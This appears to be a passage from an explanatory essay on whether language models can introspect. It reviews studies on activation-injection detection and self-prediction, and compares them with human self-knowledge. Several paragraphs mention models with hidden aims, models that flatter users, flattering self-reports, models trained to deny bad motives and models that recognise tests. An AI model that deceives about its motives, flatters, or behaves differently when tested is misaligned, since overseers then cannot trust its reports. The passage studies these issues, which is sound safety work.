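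Comșa and Shanahan (2025), in *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?*, use a less strict standard for introspection than Lindsey does. They count a model correctly inferring its own temperature, the setting that controls how randomly it chooses words, as a minimal case of introspection. Lindsey would not count this if the model did it by noticing how odd its own sentences were, because a reader could do the same.

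In a different test, researchers alter a model's activations while it reads one of nine sentences, and the model has to identify which one. Rubin, Timmel and colleagues (2026) found in *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection* that OLMo 3 32B could do this 90% of the time before any post-training, compared with 11% for guessing. But a very simple classifier that read the model's activations was right 99% of the time, and a classifier did much better than chance even on untrained networks with random weights. The change leaves such an obvious trace that a model can succeed without any general ability to examine itself. The model's accuracy also fell to 38% when the researchers made the change at a slightly later layer.

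A model that only reacts to its own states, without representing them, might still be useful to a developer, just as a smoke alarm is useful without understanding fire. A more serious limitation is that these models seem to detect only what is unusual. A model that had learned to flatter people in every conversation, or that had always had a hidden aim, would have nothing unusual to detect.

### Are people any better?

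Plunkett and colleagues note that their trained models' correlation of about 0.75 came close to the 0.80 that Morris and colleagues found for people choosing between homes. Adam Morris worked on both studies, and the methods are similar, but the figures do not measure quite the same thing. The figure for people averages each person's own correlation, while the figure for the models is a single correlation across 500 attributes from 100 invented characters. The people were also describing preferences they already had, without being trained to do so.

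People described their own priorities better than observers who saw all their choices, but in Blandfort and Pawar's study, an outside analyst predicted a model's behaviour better than the model did. When both received the same record of the model's past behaviour, the analyst's predictions had a correlation of 0.28 with the model's behaviour under new conditions, compared with 0.19 for the model's own predictions.

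This comparison supports only limited conclusions. The people had just made their choices, and the researchers had told them to pay attention to how they were choosing. A model that reads a record of its behaviour has no memory of it, so it starts in much the same position as the analyst. The analyst may also be better at forecasting than some of the smaller models. However, Blandfort and Pawar found that models made no better use of their own records than of another model's. If a model had private knowledge that helped it to interpret its past, its own record should have been more useful to it.

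The questions were different too. Ana had to say how much she cared about the size of a home, while the models had to predict how often they would do something wrong in many situations. People might also do badly at that, as they did when they predicted how they would behave in Latané and Darley's staged emergencies. A fair comparison would ask people how often they would abandon a correct answer in each of several dozen subjects, then measure how often they did and check whether their friends could predict it better. So far, the evidence supports only the claim that people know what they weighed in a simple choice better than an informed outsider does. Nobody has yet shown that a model has this advantage when predicting its own general habits.

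### How far to trust a model's word

It is much easier to study how an AI models itself than how a person does. Johansson and Hall could swap the photograph in someone's hand, but they could not give that person a new taste in faces and test whether they could describe it. Plunkett and colleagues did the equivalent with an AI model, training it to have new preferences about which flat Macbeth would choose and then asking it to describe them. Researchers can also inject a known concept into a model, withhold it from an identical copy, and trace which parts of the network produced the different answers. When Claude explained how it had added two numbers, researchers could compare its explanation with the calculation itself, which nobody has been able to do for a shopper explaining a choice of stockings.

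Still, a model's reports about itself are less trustworthy than a person's in some ways. The reports that matter most for safety are mostly generic and tend to flatter the model. Developers can also change what a model says about itself without changing what it is like. Macar and colleagues found a pattern in Gemma that makes the model refuse requests, and removed it because they suspected that training models to refuse also teaches them to deny having thoughts. The model then detected 64% of injections instead of 11%, while false alarms rose from 0% to 7%. If its training had been hiding a real ability to notice injections, other training could presumably teach a model to deny a bad motive. People also learn what to say about themselves, but nobody can change a person's answers as directly or quickly.

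Blandfort and Pawar advise developers not to be reassured when a model says "I would not". When developers can't measure the behaviour, Blandfort and Pawar suggest measuring a similar model or asking what AI agents in general would do, which gives a forecast that is less flattering than the model's self-report and at least as accurate. A self-report can still suggest what to test. If the model says it would return the banknote unless the customer had been rude, the developer can include rude customers in the next experiment.

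Researchers would most like to rely on a model's description of itself when they cannot run an experiment, for example because a situation is too rare or because the model would recognise the test. To do that, they need a way to tell from the model's internals whether the description comes from the trait it describes. Atkinson and colleagues have begun to study this, but only for preferences about things like washing machines, which they had instilled in the model and could express as five numbers. Nobody knows how to express a model's honesty that way, so it is not yet clear what a model's report of its own honesty should be compared with.
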